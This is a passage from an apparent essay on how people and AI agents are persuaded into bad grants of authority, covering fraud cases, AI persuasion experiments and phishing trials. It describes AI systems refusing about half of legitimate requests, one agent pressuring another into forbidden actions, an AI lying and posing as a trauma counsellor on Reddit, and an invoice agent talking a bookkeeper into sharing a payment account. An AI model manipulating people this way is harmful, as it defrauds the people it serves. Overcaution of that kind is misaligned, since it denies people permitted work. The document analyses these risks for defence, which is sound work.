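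The choice of checks also matters. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had one AI agent pressure another to request actions that its user had not approved. With no added check, the target requested a forbidden action in 47.5% of runs. The rate rose to 76.3% when the target could see where each report came from, and fell to 15% when it received verified evidence and instructions to compare each action with its permissions. Throughout, a gateway outside the model blocked any action the user had not approved. The experiment used one small model and two invented tasks, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the model often requested forbidden actions even when it had its facts right, which suggests that checking an agent's account of the facts does not remove the need to compare its request with the owner's instructions.

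For grants above the small limits, an adviser is safest if it can only refuse. Suppose a persuader has a 50% chance of deceiving the bookkeeper and, independently, a 20% chance of deceiving the adviser. If either can approve a grant alone, the persuader succeeds with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%, which is worse than having no adviser. If the grant needs the bookkeeper's approval and the adviser can only block it, the persuader must deceive both, and the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Part of that gain disappears if the bookkeeper is less careful because the adviser is there. If her chance of being deceived rises to 90%, the persuader's chance of success is 18%. It could be higher still if the same story tends to work on both of them.

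An AI adviser can also block legitimate requests. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them, and 55% with the safety prompt that made it so hard to deceive. A firm whose adviser blocked half its legitimate payments would soon want a way to overrule it, and a persuader would then try to get the bookkeeper to use that override. The owner could deny the bookkeeper that power or make every override wait a day, but urgent, legitimate payments would have to wait too.

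## People as confused deputies

Capabilities solved the confused deputy problem in Hardy's compiler by combining the name of a file with the authority to write to it. Whether they can solve the same problem when the deputy is a person depends on what kind of mistake the person makes.

A company lends an employee its authority, as the engineers lent theirs to the compiler, and an outsider can find a way to choose what the employee uses it for. But people also make bad grants of things they own, which doesn't misuse anyone else's authority. The table separates three kinds of mistake, using the bookkeeper as the example.

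| Kind of mistake | What the bookkeeper does | What she has wrong | Whose authority she uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False screen | Approves £900 for the paper supplier, while the bank receives an order to pay a thief | What she is approving | The firm's |
| Borrowed authority | Pays £9,000 because a caller pretends to be the firm's owner | Whom she is acting for | The firm's |
| Changed mind | Puts her own savings into an investment that does not exist | Whether it is a good idea | Her own |

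The kinds can overlap, since someone who approves a falsified order at work is also spending an employer's money. The simplest way to classify a case is to ask first whether the person knew what the approval would do, and then whose authority it used. The bookkeeper who shared the payment account with the invoice agent knew what she was sharing, but the account belonged to the firm, so she made a mistake with borrowed authority. If the firm's sole owner had shared it for the same reasons, the case would count as a changed mind.

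### Three signatures at Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large stock of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a *cold wallet*, whose keys stay offline. A program on the network controlled the wallet and acted only on orders signed by three authorised people.

On 21 February 2025, signers at Bybit, including its chief executive, approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets (Oman Observer, *A $1.5 billion hack*). The order they signed actually gave thieves control of the program that ran one of the wallets. The thieves took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The FBI blamed North Korea (Reuters, *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack*, 2025).

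The thieves misled Bybit's signers without needing to talk to them, by altering the web page where Bybit prepared and approved its transfers. Another company, Safe, ran the page. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim investigation, which found that the thieves appeared to have got into a Safe developer's computer. They altered the page from there, and it still worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers.

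This is close to what happened to the compiler, because Bybit supplied the authority and an outsider chose what it would do. One important difference is that each signature was valid only for the exact order that the signer's device had signed, so the name and the authority were already joined inside the machines. But the order didn't match its description on the screen. Joining name and authority protects a person only if what the person sees is joined to them too, which is the purpose of the rule "what you see is what you sign".

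The signers kept their keys on separate devices, but Fierman, quoted in Communications of the ACM, says they approved the order without verifying its full details on those devices. Even a careful signer might have approved it. Rivas and colleagues show that such devices display the order's main content as a long string of characters, if at all. The clearest warning sign was a setting that let the wallet run somebody else's code with its own powers, but Bybit had legitimately signed an order with that setting in January.

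Requiring three signatures gave Bybit less protection than it seemed to. If three signers check an order independently and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a bad one, all three will miss it on average once in 1,000 attempts. Bybit's signers relied on the same altered page, so the second and third signatures added little. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an analysis that draws much the same lesson.

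Rivas and colleagues suggest several designs that might have prevented the theft:

- A simpler wallet could have made transfers and nothing else. No order could then have handed over control, and the devices could have shown each transfer in readable form.
- An internal service could have compared every signed order with the company's policies.
- Devices that display structured messages could have helped even if the thieves had taken over the signers' laptops, although current standards still can't translate an order nested inside another one.

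A transfer-only wallet would not have been enough if the signers had kept approving orders they couldn't read, because the thieves could have substituted their own address as the recipient. But the wallet usually sent ether to another Bybit wallet, so Bybit could have restricted it to a short list of recipients. Readable orders and a short list together would probably have stopped this attack.

### Employees who acted for a stranger

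Many companies keep their customer records with the software firm Salesforce and can connect outside programs to those records. When an employee with sufficient rights approves a program, Salesforce issues it a token, which the program sends whenever it requests data. The token works much like a capability, and the approval is a grant.

From October 2024, criminals phoned companies' call centres and posed as IT support. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes how they talked some employees into approving a program they controlled, and others into giving up passwords and login codes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) found that in every case it observed, the attackers manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce.

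Once an employee had approved the program, the criminals did not need to log in as that employee, so two-factor authentication and password resets did not stop them. Salesforce had issued the token, so their activity could look like that of a trusted program. Some employees may not have understood what they were approving, partly because some of the programs had false names that fitted the caller's story.

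The attackers mainly stole customer data, and neither the FBI nor Google gives a total. Some victims received demands for payment in bitcoin, in some cases months after the theft. Google was also a victim in June 2025, when the attackers copied mostly public contact details of small and medium businesses before Google cut off their access. In another intrusion, the victim noticed and revoked the token after the attackers had retrieved about 10% of the data, which protected the rest. Other victims lost entire tables.

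Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends letting only a few trusted administrators approve new programs and keeping a list of programs the company has checked. It also recommends limiting who can export data in bulk and automatically blocking unusually large downloads. A call-centre employee without the right to approve programs could not have given the attackers access by approving one, even if the employee believed everything the caller said. The attackers would also have had to find and persuade an administrator.

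The engineering firm Arup lost money in a similar way in January 2024. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. According to police cited in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), everyone else on the call was a deepfake that the fraudsters had made from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totaling HK$200 million (about US$26 million), the South China Morning Post reported.

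According to Dezeen, Arup said the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems, and the employee discovered it by checking with headquarters. If the transfers were of similar size, making that check after the first one would have saved about HK$187 million. A rule that someone must call a known number before any payment to a new account might have prevented the whole loss. The payment system would have to enforce the rule, because an employee who believes a transaction is secret has a reason not to call anyone.

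### Owners who changed their minds

Investment fraud is different because the victims usually pay with their own money and know that they are paying. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), fake cryptocurrency investments caused $7.2 billion of reported losses in 2025, more than any other source of loss to Americans. Losses from investment fraud of all kinds were $8.65 billion across 72,984 complaints, or about $118,500 per complaint. Losses from *business email compromise*, in which criminals typically impersonate a supplier or executive to divert a payment, were $3.05 billion. These figures cover only reported losses, but they suggest that criminals take more money by persuading people to invest than by tricking people into using their authority on the criminals' behalf.

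The fraud usually starts with a message or an advertisement. The fraudsters gradually win the person's trust and direct them to an investment site that shows fake profits, which encourage them to send more money. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* explains that victims keep sending money until they run out or discover the fraud.

The invented profits appear on the fraudsters' own site, so this is not another case of a false screen. The victim's bank displays the correct amount and recipient, and the victim intends to make that payment, so a signing device with a perfectly clear display would confirm it.

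Such payments are common. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of the year, and in most cases the fraudsters never gained direct control of an account. That share covers many kinds of fraud, including online purchases that never arrived, but investment scams caused the largest losses, at S$169.8 million.

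Information from outside can help people who are being deceived. In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments and tells them about the fraud. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom had not known they were being defrauded. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from a retirement account, and another was going to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that it saved the people it notified nearly $226 million, or about $60,000 each, although nobody can know how much they would otherwise have sent.

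Information does not always work, however. In 2018 a British couple, Fiona and Robin Philipp, lost £700,000, most of their life savings, to a man who claimed to be investigating a fraud on behalf of the authorities. This was a different kind of fraud from a fake investment, but the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) gives an unusually detailed account of how firmly victims can hold to a decision:

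1. The man convinced the couple that they had to move their money to "safe accounts".
2. A police officer visited them and warned that she believed someone was defrauding them. They refused to cooperate with her.
3. Mrs Philipp went to her bank, Barclays, and ordered a payment of £400,000 to the United Arab Emirates, and three days later another of £300,000. Barclays telephoned her before making each payment, and she confirmed that she wanted it.
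4. The police visited again, and the couple again declined to be involved. The police then alerted Barclays, which froze the account.
5. Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000. When the bank refused, the couple called its fraud department and invented an urgent contract in an attempt to get the freeze lifted.
6. They accepted that it was a fraud only after the officer's third visit.

Two telephone confirmations and two police warnings did not stop them, but a freeze they could not lift saved the last £250,000.

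### How far the capability remedies reach

These incidents suggest that joining name and authority fixes false screens, that narrow authority helps when employees use borrowed authority, and that neither helps when owners change their minds. This is roughly right, but capabilities can do more for employees than it implies, and it leaves out a kind of limit that worked on the Philipps.

When an attack relies on a false screen, showing people what they are really approving works no matter how persuasive the attacker is. The thieves at Bybit relied on an altered page, so being more persuasive would not have helped them. If the signers had been able to see the real order, the thieves would have had to convince them that handing over the wallet was a good idea.

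Joining name and authority could also protect employees like the one at Arup. A face and a voice on a video call are only names, in that someone else can present them. The employee could already make large payments, so the impostors only had to say where the money should go, much as the customer only had to type the name of the billing file. Arup could have required the finance chief's digital signature on every order for an unusual payment. The finance department would then have had no authority to make such a payment alone, and the impostors could not have supplied the signature, however well they imitated him.

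Capabilities applied the same remedy to the compiler. It would be inconvenient for companies, which give finance staff standing authority so that executives do not have to sign everything. The fraudsters could also try to deceive the finance chief into signing. Narrow authority has the same limitation, since somebody at the company must be able to approve large payments or new software. But there would be fewer such people, and the company could train and supervise them more closely.

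Owners are harder to protect because they can usually undo their own restrictions. Suppose Mrs Philipp had set a daily limit of £10,000 on her account and could raise it with a phone call. She was willing to mislead her bank's fraud department, so she would presumably have made that call. The freeze worked because only the bank could lift it. Narrow authority can therefore protect an owner who has been persuaded only if someone else controls the limit or the owner has given up the power to remove it quickly.

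### Is the owner a deputy at all?

The Philipps may not belong in a discussion of confused deputies. A deputy uses someone else's authority, but Mrs Philipp was a principal. The money in the account was hers to spend, so a system that let her spend it arguably worked as it should.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar view when Mrs Philipp sued Barclays for making the payments. English law does recognise something like a confused deputy. An agent who tells a company's bank to pay out money in order to defraud the company is acting outside the authority the company gave. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect this must make inquiries before it pays. Mrs Philipp's lawyers argued that a customer deceived by a fraudster deserves the same protection, because her instruction does not reflect what she really intended.

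The court disagreed. It held that an intention can be genuine even if it rests on a lie, quoting an earlier judge's remark that "Fraud does not negative intention." A bank ordinarily has to carry out a customer's clear instruction, whether or not the payment is wise. Mrs Philipp could demand her money back from the fraudster, but she had no claim against the bank for obeying her. The judges left open a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow to try to recover the money. They said that compensating such victims was a matter for Parliament, which had just passed a law requiring a reimbursement scheme for some of them.

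The legal distinction does not quite match the one between borrowed authority and a changed mind. The court's rule concerns a dishonest agent, whereas the employee at Arup seems to have been deceived. The court said that in this kind of fraud a bank need not make inquiries about a clear instruction from the customer or from an agent who appears to have authority. An honest employee's mistake would therefore generally bind the company under English law, much as an owner's mistake binds the owner. A company that wants better protection has to limit in advance what its employees can do.

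Owners are not deputies merely because they act on behalf of their future selves. By April 2018, Mrs Philipp would certainly not have authorised the March payments, but people also regret marriages, careers and honest investments. If every regretted decision counted as a deputy's mistake, a bank could justify overruling almost any decision. A deceived person's choice may not be fully voluntary, but that doesn't make the person somebody else's agent.

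The objection is therefore correct about the classification, and the classification affects who may set the limits. An employer can restrict an employee's authority without taking away anything that belongs to the employee. No one has that power over an owner, so any limit on an owner's authority has to come from the owner's earlier agreement or from the law.

Barclays relied on an earlier agreement. Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that this agreement allowed the bank to refuse a payment it reasonably believed to be connected with fraud. The court noted that without this term, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue the bank if its refusal had caused her a loss. The term did not require Barclays to refuse, so it protected her only when the bank chose to use it.

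In Singapore, the law has allowed police since July 2025 to order banks to restrict a person's accounts if they reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025). One 75-year-old woman sent about S$600,000 over three or four years to someone posing as Elon Musk, believing that he needed her help to save his business. Mothership (2026) reported that the payments stopped only when the police intervened with such an order.

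The police rarely use this power. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports 12 orders by mid-February 2026, while the police recorded 2,256 investment scams in the first half of that year. Nine of the 12 orders were still in force. The police had lifted one because they no longer considered the person at risk, and two had expired after five extensions, the most the law allows.

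The orders also restrict ordinary spending. Anyone under an order has to apply to the police to withdraw their own money. Ten of the 12 had done so to pay for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. A spending limit would be less disruptive, but the banks said it would require significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize it.

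## How persuasive AI is

A human talked the Philipps into sending £700,000 abroad, and human callers got office staff to approve a hostile program. The argument that persuasion defeats capability security depends on AI becoming more persuasive than these people. Researchers have compared AI with human persuaders in many experiments, but they measured opinions and small donations, not grants of access.

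### The picture up to 2025

Early results suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, and the margin of error ranged from slightly less persuasive than people to slightly more.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not answer objections. When Hölbling and colleagues allowed for differences in model, topic and format, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, but 12 comparisons are too few to support much adjustment of this kind.

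*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people discuss politics with 19 language models. The conversations moved people's views by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. This counts against the idea that AI would persuade mainly by adapting to each listener, though demographics are a crude guide to a person compared with years of their email.

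### AI against debaters and canvassers

Those participants had no human experts to compare the AI with. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues supplied them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting the data. The first three experiments worked like this:

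1. A participant rated one of ten positions on British policy, by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A website matched the participant at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about something unpolitical. It did not reveal whether the partner was human.
3. The two exchanged typed messages, typically for about 14 minutes.
4. The participant rated the position again, and the researchers compared the change with the change among people who had had the unpolitical chat.

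The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters also had about five practice conversations each. For the third experiment, the team hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour.

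AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, it moved people's views by an average of 13.9 points. The debaters moved them by 6.0 points less than AI did. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved people's views by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 less than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that no individual human persuader did better than AI's average. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

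In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. These figures come from the paper's November revision, which is a better source than the first version, from June 2026. Clark reports the June figures in *Import AI 462*. The gap between the AI and the canvassers was smaller in that version (10.8 pence instead of 14.7), and the AI was described as nearly three times as effective.

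Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate their views again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment received another £1, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

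Fading matters much less for access to a computer system than for an election months away, because the bookkeeper has to agree only long enough to press "share", and the agent's token then works until somebody revokes it. The decay suggests that delays could help, but the follow-up came months later, so it doesn't show how much persuasion wears off during a 24-hour hold.

### Speed and volume

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why the experts lost. They brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The researchers also held some of the AIs to the debaters' typical message length and typing speed.

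| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

Coaching helped the debaters but did not close the gap. Slowing the AI down did close it, and left the two level.

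The likely reason is the amount of information. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while a restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the restricted AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood were lower too, but by only about half as much.

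It is less clear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of speed, because the researchers restricted both together.

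False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

When the invoice agent asks for access in the bookkeeper's chat window, it can write any amount at any speed. The operating system could limit this, for example to 50 words every 90 seconds. Such a limit would give the bookkeeper more time to check the agent's claims, and would work without anyone having to recognise manipulation. In a 14-minute conversation, reducing the number of claims from 37 to 12 would increase the time she has for each from about 23 seconds to 70.

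But the benefit is probably limited. The restriction removed AI's lead over expert debaters, but the restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points. Human fraudsters work at human speed and still take billions of pounds a year from their victims. An agent could also spread 37 claims over a fortnight, so the firm would have to count everything the agent had written in support of a request, including messages sent through other programs.

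Honest agents would have to wait too. An agent that found 40 real mismatches and needed one short message for each would take an hour to report them. The firm might put ordinary findings in a file and slow down only requests for access, but an agent could then fill the file with arguments. This is one reason to prefer the fixed form described earlier.

### Arguing with a machine

The participants in those experiments did not know whether they were talking to an AI. The bookkeeper does know, but experiments by Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung suggest that this knowledge would not put her on her guard.

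In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was another participant, and others believed it was a chatbot. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

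This seems to be because people see little point in arguing with something they can't convince. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. People who disagree with another person tend to look for objections, and finding them helps protect their own view. Participants made less effort to do this with the AI.

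Few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the effect may be weaker when a mistake would cost them money. The result still makes it doubtful that a label saying "you are talking to an AI" would protect anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

People who do argue back may not get far. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. If the bookkeeper questions the agent about the five o'clock deadline, it may give her more reasons to believe in the deadline, so she would do better to ask the supplier. MIT Sloan advises companies to have employees check an AI's output outside the chat.

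### Where the influence goes missing

Sceptics accept the experimental results but doubt that they hold outside the lab. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional. Besides typed conversation, this estimate covers building relationships, getting attention and influencing crowds, and Linch sees few signs of AI matching professionals at these.

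Linch is particularly critical of the donation experiment because nobody could give more than £1. By contrast, the fundraising firm had previously collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 ordinary donors, or about £36.50 each. An AI that gets an extra 15 pence out of someone who has just received a pound might not be able to get an extra £15 out of someone's savings, let alone the use of an employer's bank account.

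The experiments could also underestimate AI, because researchers have to treat participants ethically and a thief's AI would not. Linch cites a trial in which researchers in Zurich let GPT-4o argue with unsuspecting members of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts did better than 98% of the human users, whereas OpenAI's paid raters had placed the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap may not mean much. But the AI also lied freely in the Reddit trial, and in one case posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects in the world, and admits that this is an overall impression.

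In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for those effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to hold text-message conversations with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

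The polling argument is weak. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Advertisements also can't answer objections, so their failure is weak evidence about AI in conversation. The reply rate is better evidence. Consistent with it, Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. Participants in an experiment have already agreed to pay attention, and Tadepalli argues that this makes them unusually easy to persuade.

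Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes the same point more generally, arguing that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not change politics much.

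These arguments are stronger against mass persuasion than against theft. If a chatbot contacted 10,000 people and got the same response as the campaign did, 170 would reply, and between 17 and 34 would stay for an hour. That would be useless for winning an election but might be enough for a thief, who needs only one person with the right access. But employees may be more suspicious of strangers than voters are, and most of those who stayed would have nothing worth stealing.

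### An agent that already has her attention

The bookkeeper's invoice agent already has her attention. She opened the chat window herself, she reads its messages because her work depends on them, and she has seen it find real mistakes. Low reply rates among strangers are therefore weak evidence of how persuasive agents are to the staff who use them all day.

Trust could matter as much as attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They suggest this could give humans an advantage, since an AI that out-persuades a stranger may not out-persuade a friend or a family doctor. An AI agent that has been useful to someone for a year might gain some of the same advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also say nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations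 last longer or add up.

This is a good reply to the argument about attention, but it doesn't show that such an agent could obtain whatever it requested. People who work with an agent also learn what is normal for it. A bookkeeper who has seen an agent read invoices for a year may find a sudden request to make payments stranger than the same request from a new agent. The firm also keeps records of what its agent wrote, while the victim of an anonymous caller usually has no such records. And the agent has to be working against the firm, either because its maker designed it badly or because an attacker has gained control of it.

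The firm also decides how much of her attention the agent gets. It could remove the agent's access to the chat window, or let the agent write to her only when she asks a question.

None of these studies measures whether an AI can persuade someone to grant it high-stakes access when that person has been warned and has time to think. The table compares the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with such a request.

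| | The experiments | A request for the firm's payment account |
|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | An opinion, or a gift of up to £1 | Whether to let an agent spend the firm's money |
| Cost of a mistake | Nothing, or a few pence | Thousands of pounds, and perhaps a job |
| Warning | None that the partner might be an AI | The firm can train its staff and write rules |
| Time to decide | An answer straight after the conversation | As long as the firm's rules require |
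| Relationship | Strangers | Possibly months of working together |
| Other people | Nobody to consult | Colleagues, the owner and the supplier |

Most of these differences should make the payment account harder to obtain, but the working relationship could make it easier. The 13.9 points are an average shift along a scale, not the chance of success. Whether a shift changes a decision depends on where the person started. Suppose a bookkeeper would share the account only if their willingness reached 90 out of 100. A shift of 14 points would be enough if they began at 80 but not if they began at 20. Nobody has measured where bookkeepers begin, or whether a shift of the same size is possible when their employer's money is at risk.

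The results weaken one of the sceptical positions described earlier, that evolution has left machines little room to surpass people at persuasion. In typed conversations lasting about 15 minutes, AI has already surpassed the experts researchers could recruit. Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on who the best human persuaders are. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers, and that people might do better in speech or face to face. The models they tested are no longer the newest.

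### How Google DeepMind tracks manipulation

Developers of AI have reasons to measure manipulation before they release a model. Google DeepMind does so under a set of rules for dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to them in September of that year. The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if it meets these conditions:

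- It has "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
- It can do this in "identified high stakes contexts", over the course of people's interactions with it.
- The result could reasonably be expected to include "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

If tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold, the company must analyse the risk and plan a response. Before releasing a model that has reached it, the company must also produce a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, on the grounds that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It describes research on the subject as "nascent" and warns that the threshold may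 change substantially.

The threshold is a poor guide to whether a model could talk someone into a bad grant of authority. Stealing £9,000 from one firm would not count as harm at severe scale, although thousands of such thefts might, and so might a single grant by someone who controls a power grid. Google DeepMind also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. Its separate threshold for models that might escape human control by themselves covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get round basic oversight, but does not mention persuading the people in charge.

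The company's tests are more directly relevant. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told an AI to manipulate people's choices about simulated investments and dietary supplements. They measured how often it succeeded and how often it tried, with and without such instructions. It used manipulative tactics most when told to, and had the least success on health.

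King reports that success in one subject did not predict success in another, and cautions that laboratory behaviour does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. If that holds more widely, somebody would have to test directly how well an AI could obtain a payment account, because neither its effect on political opinions nor its skill at raising money for charity would predict this. The company's next studies will cover sound, video and images, as well as the abilities of AI agents.

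## What trials of training, warnings and logins found

Researchers have also run large trials to measure how often employees fall for deception at work and what reduces it. Employers have tried teaching people to refuse, warning them at the right moment, and building systems that make the mistake impossible, with very different results.

### Teaching employees to refuse

UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent 19,789 employees a fake phishing email in each of eight months of 2023. It used ten different emails, on subjects such as shared documents, traffic tickets and the dress code. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed who clicked on the links.

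The hospital had randomly divided its employees into five groups. Anyone in the control group who clicked the link in the test email saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a page that explained the test and taught them to recognise phishing. Some of these lessons were pages to read, and others included questions to answer. Some gave general advice, while others pointed out the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for.

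Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the control group and 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. When the email was about an Outlook password, 1.8% of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8% when it was about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who hadn't clicked on any of the first seven emails.

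If an attacker sends one of these emails to fifty people, and each independently has a 14% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.86⁵⁰, or 99.9%. If training lowers each person's chance to 12%, the chance of at least one click falls to 99.8%. A reduction of this size may spare a firm some incidents, but it does almost nothing against an attacker who needs only one person to click.

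One likely reason for the poor result is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who opened one and left. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because finishing a lesson that only had to be read brought no such benefit. Employees who had just taken the hospital's required yearly security course also clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

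In an older trial, training seemed to do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a large company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

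A follow-up study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. But as Ho and colleagues summarise it, trained employees did no better than those who received only an email about the consequences of failing again. Reminding people that phishing exists may therefore achieve most of what the lessons do. The study, which included interviews with 25 employees, also found that training could leave people overconfident.

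These trials are evidence against training as companies usually provide it. In laboratory studies, though, volunteers who spent 15 minutes on a lesson got better at spotting phishing, so a firm might benefit more if it made its bookkeeper practise. It would have to keep up the practice, because several studies found that the gains disappeared within months.

Employees were more useful when they reported suspicious emails. The company in the older trial gave them a button for this, and Lain and colleagues calculate that the company could have detected a new campaign within minutes of the first message. This supports the idea that one suspicious employee can protect the rest. Reporting would work less well against an AI that told each employee a different story, because a report about one message would not help anyone recognise the next.

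### Phishing emails written by AI

People wrote the emails in those trials. At first, AI was worse than human experts at writing such emails. In an early study by Fred Heiding and colleagues, up to 44% of recipients clicked when GPT-4 wrote the email, compared with up to 79% when people wrote it using psychological techniques.

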